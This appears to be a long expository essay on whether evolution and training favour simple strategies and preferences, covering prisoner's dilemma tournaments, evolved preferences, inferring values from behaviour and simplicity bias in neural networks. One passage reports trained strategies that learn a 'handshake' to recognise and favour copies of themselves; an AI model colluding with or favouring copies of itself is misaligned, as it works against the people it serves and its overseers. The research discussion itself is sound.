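Much of the confidence in simple strategies comes from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He asked game theorists for programs, and in the first tournament each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other. Tit for tat had the highest score in both tournaments, and many people concluded that it was a good strategy in general. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how success is measured.

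The winner also depends on who else enters. Suppose one program that always defects joins a large field of tit for tat programs and programs that always cooperate, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over 200 rounds, the defector averages 5 per round against the programs that always cooperate and 1.02 against tit for tat. Tit for tat averages 3 against every program except the defector. The defector therefore comes first if more than about half of the field always cooperates.

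In 1987 Axelrod let strategies evolve instead. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how each strategy was a list of 70 bits, with a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. Strategies similar to tit for tat became common, although cooperation sometimes collapsed. Tit for tat takes 70 bits in this code, like every other strategy. Many lists may still behave like it, because most histories never occur between cooperators and the bits for those histories can take any value.

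### Strategies trained against a large field

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger tournament with 176 strategies from the Axelrod library, a free collection of programs for the game. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the whole tournament was repeated 50,000 times. Some of the strategies had been trained, usually by an evolutionary algorithm that started with 40 variants, kept the best 10 in each generation, replaced the rest with altered copies, and ran for 500 generations.

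The top 11 strategies were all trained ones. This table gives some of the average scores per round.

| Strategy | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 64 moves | trained | 2.955 |
| Finite automaton with 16 states | trained | 2.952 |
| Table of 64 probabilities | trained | 2.938 |
| Small neural network | trained | 2.912 |
| Finite automaton with 4 states | trained | 2.910 |
| Table of 4 probabilities | trained | 2.901 |
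| Desired Belief Strategy, which models its opponent | designed | 2.857 |
| Winner12, a table of 8 moves | from earlier research | 2.849 |

The best table has one entry for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Tit for tat never won the tournament. It also never won a match, because it can't defect more often than its opponent. The strategy of always defecting won about 162 of its 175 matches but wasn't among the 15 highest scorers.

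The top strategies still resemble tit for tat in that they cooperate with each other, retaliate quickly, and never defect first. Their extra complexity helps them exploit weaker opponents, but the benefit is small. Going from 4 states to 16 raises the score by 0.042 per round, or 0.0035 for each added state. If each state lowered the score by 0.01 per round, as in the earlier examples, the 4-state automaton would have the higher net score.

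Training also found simple strategies sooner. It produced Winner12, whose table has eight moves, in fewer than ten generations, which isn't surprising, since there are only 256 such tables. There are about 18 quintillion tables with 64 moves, and 500 generations with 30 new variants each would test only about 15,000 of them. Training can still find a good one because a table with good moves for a few common situations scores better than one without them, so improvements can accumulate.

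In a tournament where each move had a 5% chance of flipping by mistake, the Desired Belief Strategy came first, with 2.573 points per round. It took six times as long to run as a trained automaton that scored 2.515. The tournament did not penalize running time.

The trained strategies had an advantage because they had practised against many of the programs they later met. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* describes tournaments with randomly chosen entrants, where 10 of the 15 best strategies in error-free play were again trained. This makes it less likely that they succeeded only against one particular set of opponents. But the entrants all came from a collection of programs that people had written or trained for this game, and an unknown agent's ancestors may never have met anything like them.

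The training goal also mattered. Harper and colleagues trained a few strategies to take over a population rather than to score well against the library. Two of these learned a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. A search that rewards takeover can therefore produce an agent that treats copies of itself very differently from other agents.

### Does more memory help?

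Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, simulated populations of 100 players who occasionally make mistakes. A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, while a memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last move. When players could use only the four reactive strategies that involve no randomness, always defecting was the most common, and in one example it accounted for 62% of the population over time.

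Among the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, "win-stay, lose-shift" did best when cooperators gave up little. It repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, whereas two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating for a long time. Under strong selection, win-stay, lose-shift made up almost the whole population. Once cooperators gave up more than about half of what the other player gained, always defecting became the most common strategy again.

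Win-stay, lose-shift needs more information than tit for tat, but as a finite automaton it also has just two states. It is tat for tit with a cooperative first move. So this result favours longer memory but not more states.

Baek and colleagues also let players cooperate with any probability, which made one odd strategy successful. It cooperates only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. A mutant that always defects would earn more, and always defecting is one of the simplest strategies to describe in English. But it requires all four of the probabilities that mutation changes to be exactly zero, which almost never happens at random, so a population can keep the odd strategy.

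Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, studied competition between players with different amounts of memory. Each player occasionally tries a random new strategy and tends to keep it if it earns a higher payoff. A player without memory draws one probability of cooperating, a reactive player draws two, and a memory-one player draws four. Players with less memory often win, even though the model doesn't penalize memory.

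Players with less memory have an advantage because they find extreme strategies more easily. If defecting is the better choice, a good strategy hardly ever cooperates. When a player's probabilities of cooperating are drawn at random, the chance that all of them are below 0.1 is one in 10 for a player without memory, one in 100 for a reactive player and one in 10,000 for a memory-one player. To test this explanation, Schmid and colleagues gave all players four random numbers and had those with less memory average theirs, which makes extreme values rare. The advantage disappeared. It remained when these players instead used the most extreme of their numbers.

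The spread of reactive players can leave everyone worse off. In one example, helping lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other player's by 1. Two memory-one players earn 0.154 each. A reactive player earns 0.184 against a memory-one player, so reactive players spread, but two reactive players earn only 0.140 each. Memory-one players won when helping lowered the helper's payoff only slightly and selection was very strong. Ease of discovery therefore mattered most where cooperation was hard to sustain and players needed to find defection quickly.

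In *The world of strategies with memory*, Kuklin, Porichansky and colleagues (2019) started with every strategy that uses up to a certain number of the opponent's previous moves, so none had to be discovered. They then repeatedly removed the least successful strategies. The winners always had the longest memory allowed and were at or near the maximum complexity.

However, most of the strategies they started with were already complex by their measure. They write a strategy as a string of bits, replace each bit with its difference from the next one, and count how many times they must do this to get only zeros. For example, 0001 becomes 0011, then 0101, 1111 and 0000, so its complexity is 4. Half of all strings have the maximum complexity and another quarter are one step below it. At the longest memory they simulated, 15 out of 16 main rules also use all of the available memory. A strategy picked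 at random would probably have had both properties, so this is weak evidence that complexity helps.

More recent work searches for good strategies with longer memories. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* trains agents to increase both their own payoff and their lead over their opponents. It reports that this produced a strategy with a two-round memory that earned more than nearly every opponent in the study. Adding the strategy to a large population also raised the total payoff. As with the Axelrod library, the training opponents included classic strategies, so we don't know how the strategy would do against very different ones.

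### Larger brains for harder tasks

Outside games, the same question is easier to study because the best strategy doesn't depend on what others do. Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015), in *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, evolved artificial agents that had to decide which of two sources was producing a stream of signals. Each signal was a pair of bits, mostly 01 from one source and mostly 10 from the other. They made the task harder by making the bits less reliable. Fitness depended only on the number of correct answers, with no penalty for a large brain.

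At full strength, the easiest source produces the correct pair 81% of the time and the opposite pair 1% of the time, so an agent that relies on a single informative pair is right almost 99% of the time. For the hardest source, the figures are 36% and 16%, and the same agent is right only 69% of the time. An agent that counts pairs and waits until one answer is four ahead is right about 96% of the time on the hardest source, but counting requires more machinery.

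All populations started with 25 to 30 connections per brain, and all lost some in the first few hundred generations. After 10,000 generations, agents with the easiest tasks had about 15 to 20 connections. Those with the hardest tasks had nearly 35, and the number still seemed to be growing. These agents also used a longer series of signals.

Brains shrank at first even though size carried no fitness penalty, possibly because mutations can disrupt a large brain in more ways. But this initial decline didn't predict a population's final brain size. Someone who examined these agents after 300 generations would have concluded that evolution favours small brains, even for tasks where it later favoured large ones.

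### No strategy wins for good

García and van Veelen argue that no strategy, however sophisticated, can win permanently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At any equilibrium, a mutant that does equally well can spread by chance, which allows a second mutant to spread that couldn't have before. In the earlier example, unconditional cooperators replace tit for tat, and defectors then exploit the cooperators.

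García and van Veelen tested whether such indirect invasions happen in practice by simulating finite automata with no fixed limit on the number of states. Mutations could add or delete a state, or change a move or a transition. In populations of more than 500, indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of departures from an equilibrium, and in populations of 1,000, for up to 100%. The populations went back and forth between cooperation and defection.

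The argument covers every strategy that follows a fixed rule, even those that no computer could carry out, so more intelligent strategies aren't exempt. García and van Veelen conclude that how new strategies arise matters more for cooperation than how clever the strategies are. This doesn't conflict with the success of win-stay, lose-shift in the model by Baek and colleagues, because that model had only 16 strategies and its players made mistakes. Mistakes give different payoffs to strategies that would otherwise behave identically.

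A tournament measures how well a strategy does against a fixed list of opponents. Harper and colleagues trained their strategies against such a list, so an improvement in one generation was still useful in the next. But in an evolving population, a complicated way to exploit an opponent loses its value once that opponent dies out.

The simulations also showed that large automata, like long genomes, aren't necessarily sophisticated or well adapted. Automata tend to accumulate states that don't affect their behaviour, which programmers call bloat. García and van Veelen had to adjust the mutation rates to limit this, and compared strategies only after reducing each to its smallest equivalent automaton.

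### Strategies from language models

Language models can now write strategies, which is a very different way to search for them than mutation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After every ten rounds, the agents could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers measured complexity by the number of separate paths through a program and by an estimate of how hard the program is to understand.

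In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs got steadily simpler. Early versions analysed the opponent's code, but the agents later dropped this for variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, the programs got more complex until a slight decline at the end. As with the evolved brains, the same search process produced simpler strategies in one task and more complex ones in another. However, tit for tat is common in language models' training text, so the agents may have recalled it instead of discovering that it was good.

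Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four language models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and had the same models turn them into programs. The programs competed in simulated populations of 12. With equal numbers of each kind and no mistakes, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each move, aggressive strategies took over more often than they had without mistakes in all 12 combinations.

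Revision also helped the aggressive strategies, which took over in 23% of runs instead of 2% after Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar measured how varied the strategies' behaviour was but not how long the programs were, so we can't tell whether the winners were simpler than the losers. The prompts also fixed how many strategies of each kind there were at the start, so the results show which strategies persist, not which are likely to arise in the first place.

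Language models can also choose each move themselves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven tournaments in which they played against classic strategies and made almost 32,000 decisions. A Bayesian algorithm, which updates its estimates as it observes its opponent, performed well throughout. More memory isn't always helpful either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall makes language-model agents less inclined to cooperate. In one example, though, a model that could see 80 earlier rounds summed them up as steady cooperation and reasoned much like a tit-for-tat player. Its behaviour was easy to describe, even though each move took a great deal of computation.

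### When payoff outweighs ease of discovery

A higher payoff helps a complex strategy only after the strategy has appeared, as with the rare biomorph, so it matters how long conditions stay the same. Suppose a complex strategy that would displace a simple one appears once every 10,000 generations on average. If the other players change enough after 1,000 generations to remove its advantage, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in time. If conditions stay the same for 100,000 generations, it is almost certain to appear.

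A complex strategy evolves much sooner if partial versions of it are already useful, as with the tables of 64 moves. Varied opponents help too, because a strategy scores a little more for each kind it can recognise. Against a single kind of opponent, most of the 64 entries would not affect the score.

The higher payoff must also exceed the penalty for the extra machinery. In the tournament by Harper and colleagues, even a small penalty per state would cancel the advantage of 16 states over 4. But in the hardest of Kvam's tasks, a brain that relied on one informative signal would get almost a third of the answers wrong, so a larger brain could be worth a considerable penalty.

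We should therefore expect simple strategies mainly from agents whose ancestors faced easy problems, few kinds of opponents or little time to adapt. An agent that can travel between planets or write software is probably the product of a long search involving many hard problems. Its strategy for dealing with strangers could still be simple if its ancestors rarely met any, because selection would have had few opportunities to improve it.

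## Evolved preferences, and whether simplicity reveals an agent's values

An agent doesn't need a separate rule for dealing with strangers if it has preferences and can work out which action best satisfies them. Evolution then shapes the preferences, and behaviour follows from them. Economists model this by giving each player a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the player likes it. The player acts on this function, but its number of offspring depends on the payoffs of the game, so players can evolve to care about things other than their own payoffs.

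If simple preferences are easier to evolve, we might be able to guess what an unknown agent values. We might also try to infer an agent's values from its behaviour by looking for the simplest values that explain it. This is much harder, because very different values can explain the same behaviour about equally simply.

### When caring about others pays

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a game in which two players each choose a number, which we can think of as effort. A player who chooses a_i while the other chooses a_j gets

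a_i(κa_j + m − a_i).

This is the externality game. The constant κ measures how much each player's effort helps the other, or harms them if κ is negative, and m sets how much effort is worth on its own.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and m is 1. A player who cares only about its own payoff does best to choose 0.5 + 0.25a_j. An altruistic player values the other's payoff at a fraction α of its own, so it chooses 0.5 + 0.25(1 + α)a_j. This table shows what happens when two players with the same preferences meet.

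| Weight on the other's payoff (α) | Effort | Payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Players who value both payoffs equally do best together, but a selfish player among them gets 0.510, so selfishness can spread. Among players who put a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff, a selfish player gets only 0.465 and one with a weight of 1 gets 0.450. The economist Alex Possajennikov showed that the only evolutionarily stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), which is 1/3 when κ is 0.5. If κ is −0.5, the stable weight is −0.2, so players are spiteful, and each gets 0.156, less than the 0.160 selfish players would get.

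Altruism is an advantage in this game because other players can see it. A selfish player who knows that its partner is an altruist expects the partner to put in more effort. That makes the selfish player's own effort more valuable, so it works harder. A lone altruist with a weight of 1/3 gets 0.446 among selfish players, slightly more than the 0.444 they get from each other. If they couldn't see its preferences and kept their effort at 0.667, the altruist would choose 0.722 and get only 0.441.

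In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) found that visible altruism can also produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gives a weight δ to the other's payoff and 1 − δ to its own. It wants to cooperate with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and to defect against a defector if δ is below (P − S)/(T − S). Players who meet both conditions reciprocate, although no one programmed them to.

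With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no player can meet both conditions, because the first requires a weight above 0.4 and the second a weight below 0.2. If mutual cooperation pays 4.5 instead of 3, any weight between 0.1 and 0.2 meets both. In the simulations, where T was 5, cooperation evolved when R was above 4. If P is 1 and S is 0, the two conditions also become compatible when R is above 4.

### One game or many

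Most models of this kind allow only players who adjust to each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues added players who always make the same effort. Among altruists with a weight of 1/3, a player who always chooses 0.75 does as well as everyone else. If working out the best reply lowers a player's payoff at all, the player who always chooses 0.75 does better and spreads, much as unconditional cooperators replace tit for tat. But once everyone always chooses 0.75, a mutant who always chooses 0.6875 gets 0.473, compared with their 0.469. Mutants who make even less effort can then spread, until effort is back at the selfish level of 0.667. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that always choosing the selfish level is the only evolutionarily stable strategy when working out replies lowers payoffs, however slightly.

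The result can change if agents play many different games. A player with fixed actions must store a separate action for each game or fit some of them poorly, whereas a player with a utility function can use the same weight α in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore deducted a penalty for each different action that a fixed-action player used. For a player with a utility function, they deducted a penalty for one parameter, plus 0.00001 for calculating replies.

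They simulated ten players who faced two versions of the externality game over 30 rounds. In each round, a player usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. They point out that this is closer to learning than to genetic inheritance.

In one experiment, the games were equally common and the penalty was 0.001 per parameter. The first game had almost no side effects (κ = 0.001), while κ in the second varied from −0.9 to 0.9. Altruism evolved when the second game had strong positive side effects, and spite when it had strong negative ones. When κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight stayed close to zero. At κ = −0.01, the two games were so similar that everyone used a single fixed action for both.

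A rare game can also determine how players behave in a common one. When one game had strong negative side effects (κ = −0.75) and the other had weak positive ones (κ = 0.05), players became spiteful even if only about 10% of their games were harmful. A rare game with strong positive side effects had the reverse effect. We therefore can't predict an agent's attitude to others from its most common interactions alone.

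The penalty per parameter has to be fairly large for utility functions to take over. Suppose half the games have κ = 0.5 and half have κ = −0.5. Against selfish players who adjust, a player can do better by committing to an effort of 0.714 in the first game and 0.429 in the second. This gains the player an average of 0.00135 per game, so a second fixed action is worth having if the penalty for it is below about 0.00135. In the simulations, a penalty of 0.0015 was enough whatever the mix of these two games. With smaller penalties, populations often alternated between selfish players who adjusted and fixed-action players who exploited them.

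A penalty of 0.0015 is only half a percent of the average payoff, but it is 150 times the penalty for calculating replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops its general ability to reason only once, whereas it has to learn each special rule and recognise when to use it.

More games would also help. If agents divided their time between a hundred games and the average gain from commitment stayed the same, a penalty of about 0.000014 per action would be enough, although fixed-action players could reduce their total penalty by treating similar games alike. However, the model also favours utility functions by letting players know the value of κ in every game without a penalty for that knowledge.

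A single weight may not suit every game either. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), when players can choose their partners, no one is sure to prevail in every game by being selfish, maximising the total payoff, or mixing these two preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention other simple preferences that might evolve, such as an aversion to inequality or to being exploited.

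### The secret handshake

Some earlier work seemed to rule out stable preferences that leave everyone worse off than they could be. Suppose everyone chooses an effort of 0.667 in the game with κ = 0.5. A mutant that can recognise its own kind could choose 0.667 against everyone else and 1 against other mutants. It would get 0.5 when it met another mutant and 0.444 otherwise, the same as everyone else gets. The economist Arthur Robson called this a secret handshake. Eddie Dekel and colleagues later showed that if every possible utility function can evolve and players can see each other's preferences, a stable population must achieve an efficient result.

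DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the handshake is complicated, because the mutant has to behave differently with different partners. If this complexity lowers fitness more than playing a fixed action would, a rare mutant falls behind before it meets enough of its own kind to benefit. They prove this for a single game and conjecture that it holds across many games.

But the reply works only while the mutants are rare. If the extra machinery lowers their payoff by 0.001, the mutants do better than everyone else once they make up about 1.8% of the population. In a small population, they could reach that share by chance, as with the mutants that undermine defection in repeated games. Penalties for complexity therefore make inefficient preferences more durable, but not permanent.

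### Learning what others want

So far the players could see each other's preferences. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) explains why agents might evolve to learn them. Players in its model take turns, and the last move determines which outcome they get. New outcomes appear over time. Each player knows how much they like each outcome, but not how much the others do.

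Imagine that you can go left or right, and then another player chooses between two outcomes. Going left leads to your best or your worst outcome, and going right leads to one of the two in between. You should go left only if the other player prefers your best outcome to your worst. If you know nothing about the other player, you will be wrong half the time.

Naive players learn what to do in each game separately, while sophisticated players remember which outcomes others have chosen and use this in new games. With 100 outcomes, there are 100 million ways to fill the four end points of this game but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes to compare. After a million games, naive players have met at most 1% of the possible games, but sophisticated players have seen about 200 choices for each pair on average.

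Robalino and Robson prove that sophisticated players who use this knowledge to choose their best moves take over when new outcomes appear at an intermediate rate. If each move has two options and the number of games between new outcomes grows as n^r, where n is the number of outcomes, the result holds for r between 1 and 3. When r is below 1, new outcomes appear too quickly for anyone to learn the others' preferences. When r is above 3, players who move just before the last player have already met most of their possible situations. Sophisticated players still take over even if their method puts them at a small disadvantage in every game.

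Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that more sophistication in modelling others isn't always better, because highly sophisticated players can't fully exploit less sophisticated ones and cooperation favours lower levels of sophistication. They can therefore explain why people's ability to model others is limited without assuming that sophistication uses up biological resources.

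*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* models a player that infers other players' utility functions from their actions. The more confident it is that another player cooperates in the same way, the more weight it gives to that player's payoff. The same preferences can then support cooperation in many games, including unfamiliar ones.

In Robalino and Robson's model, players can learn preferences from choices because everyone reliably picks the outcome they prefer on the last move. Real behaviour is harder to interpret. For example, they describe vervet monkeys that sometimes give a leopard alarm when their group is losing a fight, which makes everyone run away. A monkey that does this may understand that its rivals fear leopards, or it may once have given the alarm by accident during a fight and repeated it because it worked.

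### Many explanations for the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that we can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest explanation. It divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a strategy. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's actual strategy.

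Any reward function fits any strategy if we choose the right planner. Suppose a player always plays tit for tat. One explanation is that it wants a high payoff and expects tit for tat to achieve this, but each row of the following table also fits everything the player does.

| What the player wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It plays tit for tat whatever it wants |
| To make the move that tit for tat requires | It makes the move it wants most |
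| To avoid the move that tit for tat requires | It makes the move it wants least |

More observation wouldn't help, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour from the player in every situation. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* makes a similar point with the second explanation, showing that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

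Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these strange explanations are almost as simple as possible. Their proof starts with the shortest pair of planner and reward function that produces the agent's strategy. It takes only a few more instructions to run the planner on the reward function and get the strategy. A few more turn the strategy into a planner that ignores its reward function, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. If all these instructions take c bits, the new pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. The same method works for the other two strange explanations.

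We can also reverse any explanation by changing the sign of the reward function and making the planner do the opposite of what it did before. "The agent wants to win and plays well" then becomes "the agent wants to lose and gets everything backwards". Both changes are small, so the two explanations are nearly the same length even though the values are opposite.

The proof assumes a language in which these changes are short to write. A contrived language could favour the true values instead, but we would already have to know those values to choose it.

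Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the strange explanations, because a planner that ignores its reward function takes about as long to run as the strategy itself. Penalising only the reward function would favour one that is zero everywhere, and penalising only the planner would favour a planner that picks the move with the highest reward.

This matters if we want to help the agent. If we know nothing about how well it plans, then whatever we do, its behaviour will fit some reward function under which our action is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

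### Could the true explanation still be the simplest?

The proof doesn't show that the strange explanations are simpler than the true one, and they may contain the true one. If the shortest way to produce an agent's behaviour is to write down its real goals and run its real planner on them, then a strange explanation has to include all of that and add something. If the addition takes 50 bits, a prior that weights each explanation by 2^(−K) gives the true one about a quadrillion times more weight.

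Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this doesn't happen for humans, but they haven't proved it. They argue that a reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. An explanation has to treat this effect as a mistake and say how large it is for chocolate and for wine. The behaviour alone doesn't include these judgements.

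I don't think this is enough by itself, because a short program can determine a great many facts.

 What matters is whether the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by applying a planner to a set of goals.

Their other arguments are that people disagree about what is rational, and that after a very long search nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from mistakes. The failed search is weak evidence, since physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The disagreement is a bigger problem. If a thousand reasonable explanations are about the same length, specifying one takes only ten bits, but we can't use simplicity to choose which one.

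A brain may also not separate goals from planning. The shortest program for its behaviour might describe how its cells grow and learn, with no part that corresponds to a reward function. We could then use simplicity to predict very well what the person will do, but still not learn what they want.

Reversed explanations are harder to dismiss than the others. Adding two minus signs that cancel out to a law of physics changes nothing we want to know about physics, but here the extra signs turn what the agent wants into what it wants to avoid. A program that chooses the move with the lowest score could belong to an agent that dislikes high scores, or to one that likes them and plans badly. Both readings need the same program, so we can't use its length to choose between them.

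Looking inside the agent may help us work out what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is behaving as if his is even better. She calls, so they compare hands and the better one wins. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's behaviour, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards.

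People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Assuming that an agent usually plans well, for example, would rule out the agent that gets everything backwards, but it would also lead us to treat real mistakes as preferences.

Even knowing exactly how an agent plans may not be enough to infer its values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents that can abandon their own plans because of how they value later rewards. Their behaviour may not narrow down their reward function enough to work out what a consistent planner with the same goals would do. Ruling out some reward functions in advance may not help either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*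 (2024) reports that such restrictions leave its analysis of this kind of uncertainty largely unchanged.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing values

In the externality game with κ = 0.5, an altruist who puts a weight of 1/3 on the other player's payoff chooses an effort of 0.5 + 0.333a_j. So does a selfish player who thinks κ is 0.667. A selfish player who always overestimates κ by a third behaves like this altruist in every version of the game. Both types need one parameter, and they get the same payoffs if others can see how they will respond. We can therefore use the evolutionary argument to predict that players will choose an effort of 0.75, but not to determine whether they care about each other or misjudge the game.

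The difference matters if someone tells both players the true value of κ. The altruist already knew it and doesn't change its behaviour, while the selfish player makes less effort. They would also behave differently if they could hand money to someone else. So a prediction based on past behaviour can fail when the agent gets new information or faces a new kind of situation.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that predictions can fail even if we know an agent's goal and assume that it plans perfectly. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to get the best results for patients. It has correctly learned that A works 40% of the time and B works 60% of the time. We then ask it to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level.

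The system's choice depends on how it believes blood pressure affects the treatments. One set of beliefs implies that A will now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%. Another implies 80% for A and 40% for B. Both fit everything anyone has observed, so we can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when we can rule out a choice. In this example, we could do so only if more than half of the earlier patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, but only 40% did. Predictions from behaviour are therefore most reliable in situations that were already common when we observed the agent.

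## Neural networks trained from scratch and language models adjusted by reward

We can also try to predict agents by studying the process that produces them. Neural networks suit this approach because researchers can train thousands of them on the same task and record which rules they learn.

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed operation to each sum. It repeats this several times, and the final numbers are its output. Gradient descent changes the parameters, but the network's performance depends only on its function, the rule that links each input to an output. The parameters therefore correspond to a genotype and the function to a phenotype. Researchers call the link from parameters to function the parameter-function map.

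### Random parameters and simple functions

Networks often have more parameters than training examples. Classical learning theory suggests that such a network will fit its examples but do badly on new ones, because so many different functions fit. Suppose a network takes seven bits as input and outputs one bit. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If we train the network until it is right on 64 of the inputs, 2^64 functions still fit. A function chosen at random from these would do no better on the other 64 inputs than tossing a coin.

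Some of these functions are familiar strategies if the seven inputs are the other player's last seven moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the output is the network's next move. Always cooperating outputs 1 for all 128 combinations of inputs, and tit for tat copies the input for the most recent move.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random parameters produce each function. Their network had two layers of 40 units between the inputs and the output, which gave it about 2,000 parameters and allowed it to express almost all of the functions. They drew the parameters at random up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted the functions that appeared.

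The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one should appear about once in 89 draws. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and estimated the string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which comes from data compression and gives low values to strings with repeated patterns. Always cooperating and tit for tat are both simple by this measure. Always cooperating gives 128 ones, while tit for tat gives alternating blocks of zeros and ones, whose length depends on which input holds the latest move. The functions' probabilities stayed below the same kind of upper limit that applies to RNA structures.

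As in biology, part of the explanation is probably that simple functions depend on fewer parameters. For example, if the last number the network adds is large enough, the output is always 1 and most of the other parameters can take almost any value. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made little difference. A larger network for classifying photographs showed a similar bias when the researchers measured complexity differently.

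### How closely training follows the bias

These networks had not learned anything. To apply the result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks roughly evenly among the parameter settings that fit the training examples. If so, a function f that fits the examples S should result from training with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f, and P(S) is the probability that they produce any function that fits.

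In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that gradient descent in networks with seven inputs mostly arrives at the same functions that random draws would, among those that fit the data, but gets there far faster. They cite an earlier comparison that found the same, to a first approximation, for many data sets and kinds of network.

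To test whether the bias explains why networks do well on new inputs, Mingard and colleagues used a ten-layer network in which they could weaken the bias by making the random starting parameters vary more widely. When the parameters vary a lot, the network becomes chaotic, and small changes in the input can have large effects on the output.

They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. When the target was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic one learned something more complex. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

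The chaotic network still has a huge bias toward simple functions, the simplest of which are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But it mostly produces complex functions because they are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If each extra bit also halves the probability of each function, all levels of complexity are about equally likely overall, which is nearly true of the strongly biased network. If each extra bit divides the probability by only 1.4, functions with 20 more bits are individually about a thousand times less likely but a million times more numerous, so a random network is about a thousand times as likely to produce one of them as one of the simpler ones.

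In 10,000 samples from one comparison with 100 training examples, the strongly biased network never found a function with an estimated complexity above about 70, and the chaotic network never found one below that.

The training examples then rule out most functions that are often wrong. A function that is wrong about a share ε of the inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, that is about one in 850. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability for the best functions by how often random parameters reach that level. The result matched the main trends in the networks they trained.

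If the right rule is simple, we can often predict what a network will do on inputs it hasn't seen. But the bias helps only because the targets people care about tend to be regular. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, the strongly biased network, the chaotic network and the coin do equally badly. The detailed evidence comes from very small networks, and Mingard and colleagues did not try to explain why one successful design does somewhat better than another.

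### More data, more complex rules

A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong rule. If most photographs of water birds have water in the background, a network can classify birds quite well by detecting water. This rule is easier to learn than the birds' features, but it fails when a water bird is on land.

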